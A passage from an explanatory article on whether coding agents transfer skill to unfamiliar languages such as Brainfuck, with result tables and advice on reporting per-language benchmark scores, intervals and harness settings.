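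Weaker agents needed more than a description of the strong agents' methods. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems they solved without help, with written advice based on those methods, and with both the advice and a library of working Python functions that contained no solutions to the problems.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
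| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Written rules had helped agents on ordinary repositories, where the models already knew the languages. Here, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini apparently could not turn good advice into working code, and Haiku 4.5 could not use the code either.

### Whether this counts as transfer

There is a good case that using Python to generate Brainfuck programs shows general coding ability. The agents' knowledge of Python clearly improved their Brainfuck results. They also had to understand Brainfuck precisely, because a generator based on a misunderstanding of the language produces programs that don't work. Human programmers do much the same when they write a compiler to avoid writing machine code.

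The opposing argument is that the agents got around the unfamiliar language instead of learning to use it. Once a generator's basic functions work, most of what remains is a Python problem. Without a generator, even GPT-5.4 failed on 51 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. The agents also may not have invented the technique, since their training data could include programs that generate Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect that data and don't claim the languages were entirely new to the agents.

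Both readings fit the results because they concern different skills. The ability to plan a program, build tools and test them carried over to the new language, but fluency in writing the language directly was much weaker.

That difference matters for repair, because a generator helps little with reading existing code, and few maintainers would accept 24,500 bytes of generated code as a patch. Sharma and colleagues tested the agents only on writing new programs. A test closer to repair would give the agents faulty programs written by other people and accept only small changes.

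### What a claim of general skill should report

A developer who claims that a model has general coding skill should publish its results language by language. The invented results below show why.

| | Tasks | Projects | Resolved (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 200 | 25 | 80 | 74–85 |
| Java | 100 | 15 | 76 | 67–83 |
| Go | 40 | 6 | 55 | 40–69 |

The model resolves 76% of all 340 tasks, but that figure mostly reflects its results on Python. Weighting each language equally gives an average of 70%. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that the model fails on almost half of the Go tasks.

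The number of tasks and the interval show how far to trust each score. Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol each solved all 12 Erlang tasks in the set of less-tested languages, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. The table should also give the number of projects, because tasks from the same project are not independent.

The developer should report the harness and its version, the spending limit and the number of attempts per task, and use the same settings in every language. If a second harness gives a very different result in one language, the claim should cover only the combination the developer tested.

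Developers should report the score for the worst language separately, because a claim about every language depends on the lowest score. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If a model has a true success rate of 70% in each of ten languages, with 40 tasks per language, its worst score will be about 59% on average. A developer who finds a weak language should therefore retest the model in that language on new tasks before concluding that the weakness is real. The developer should also list any languages tested but left out, since dropping the worst one would make the model look more general than it is.
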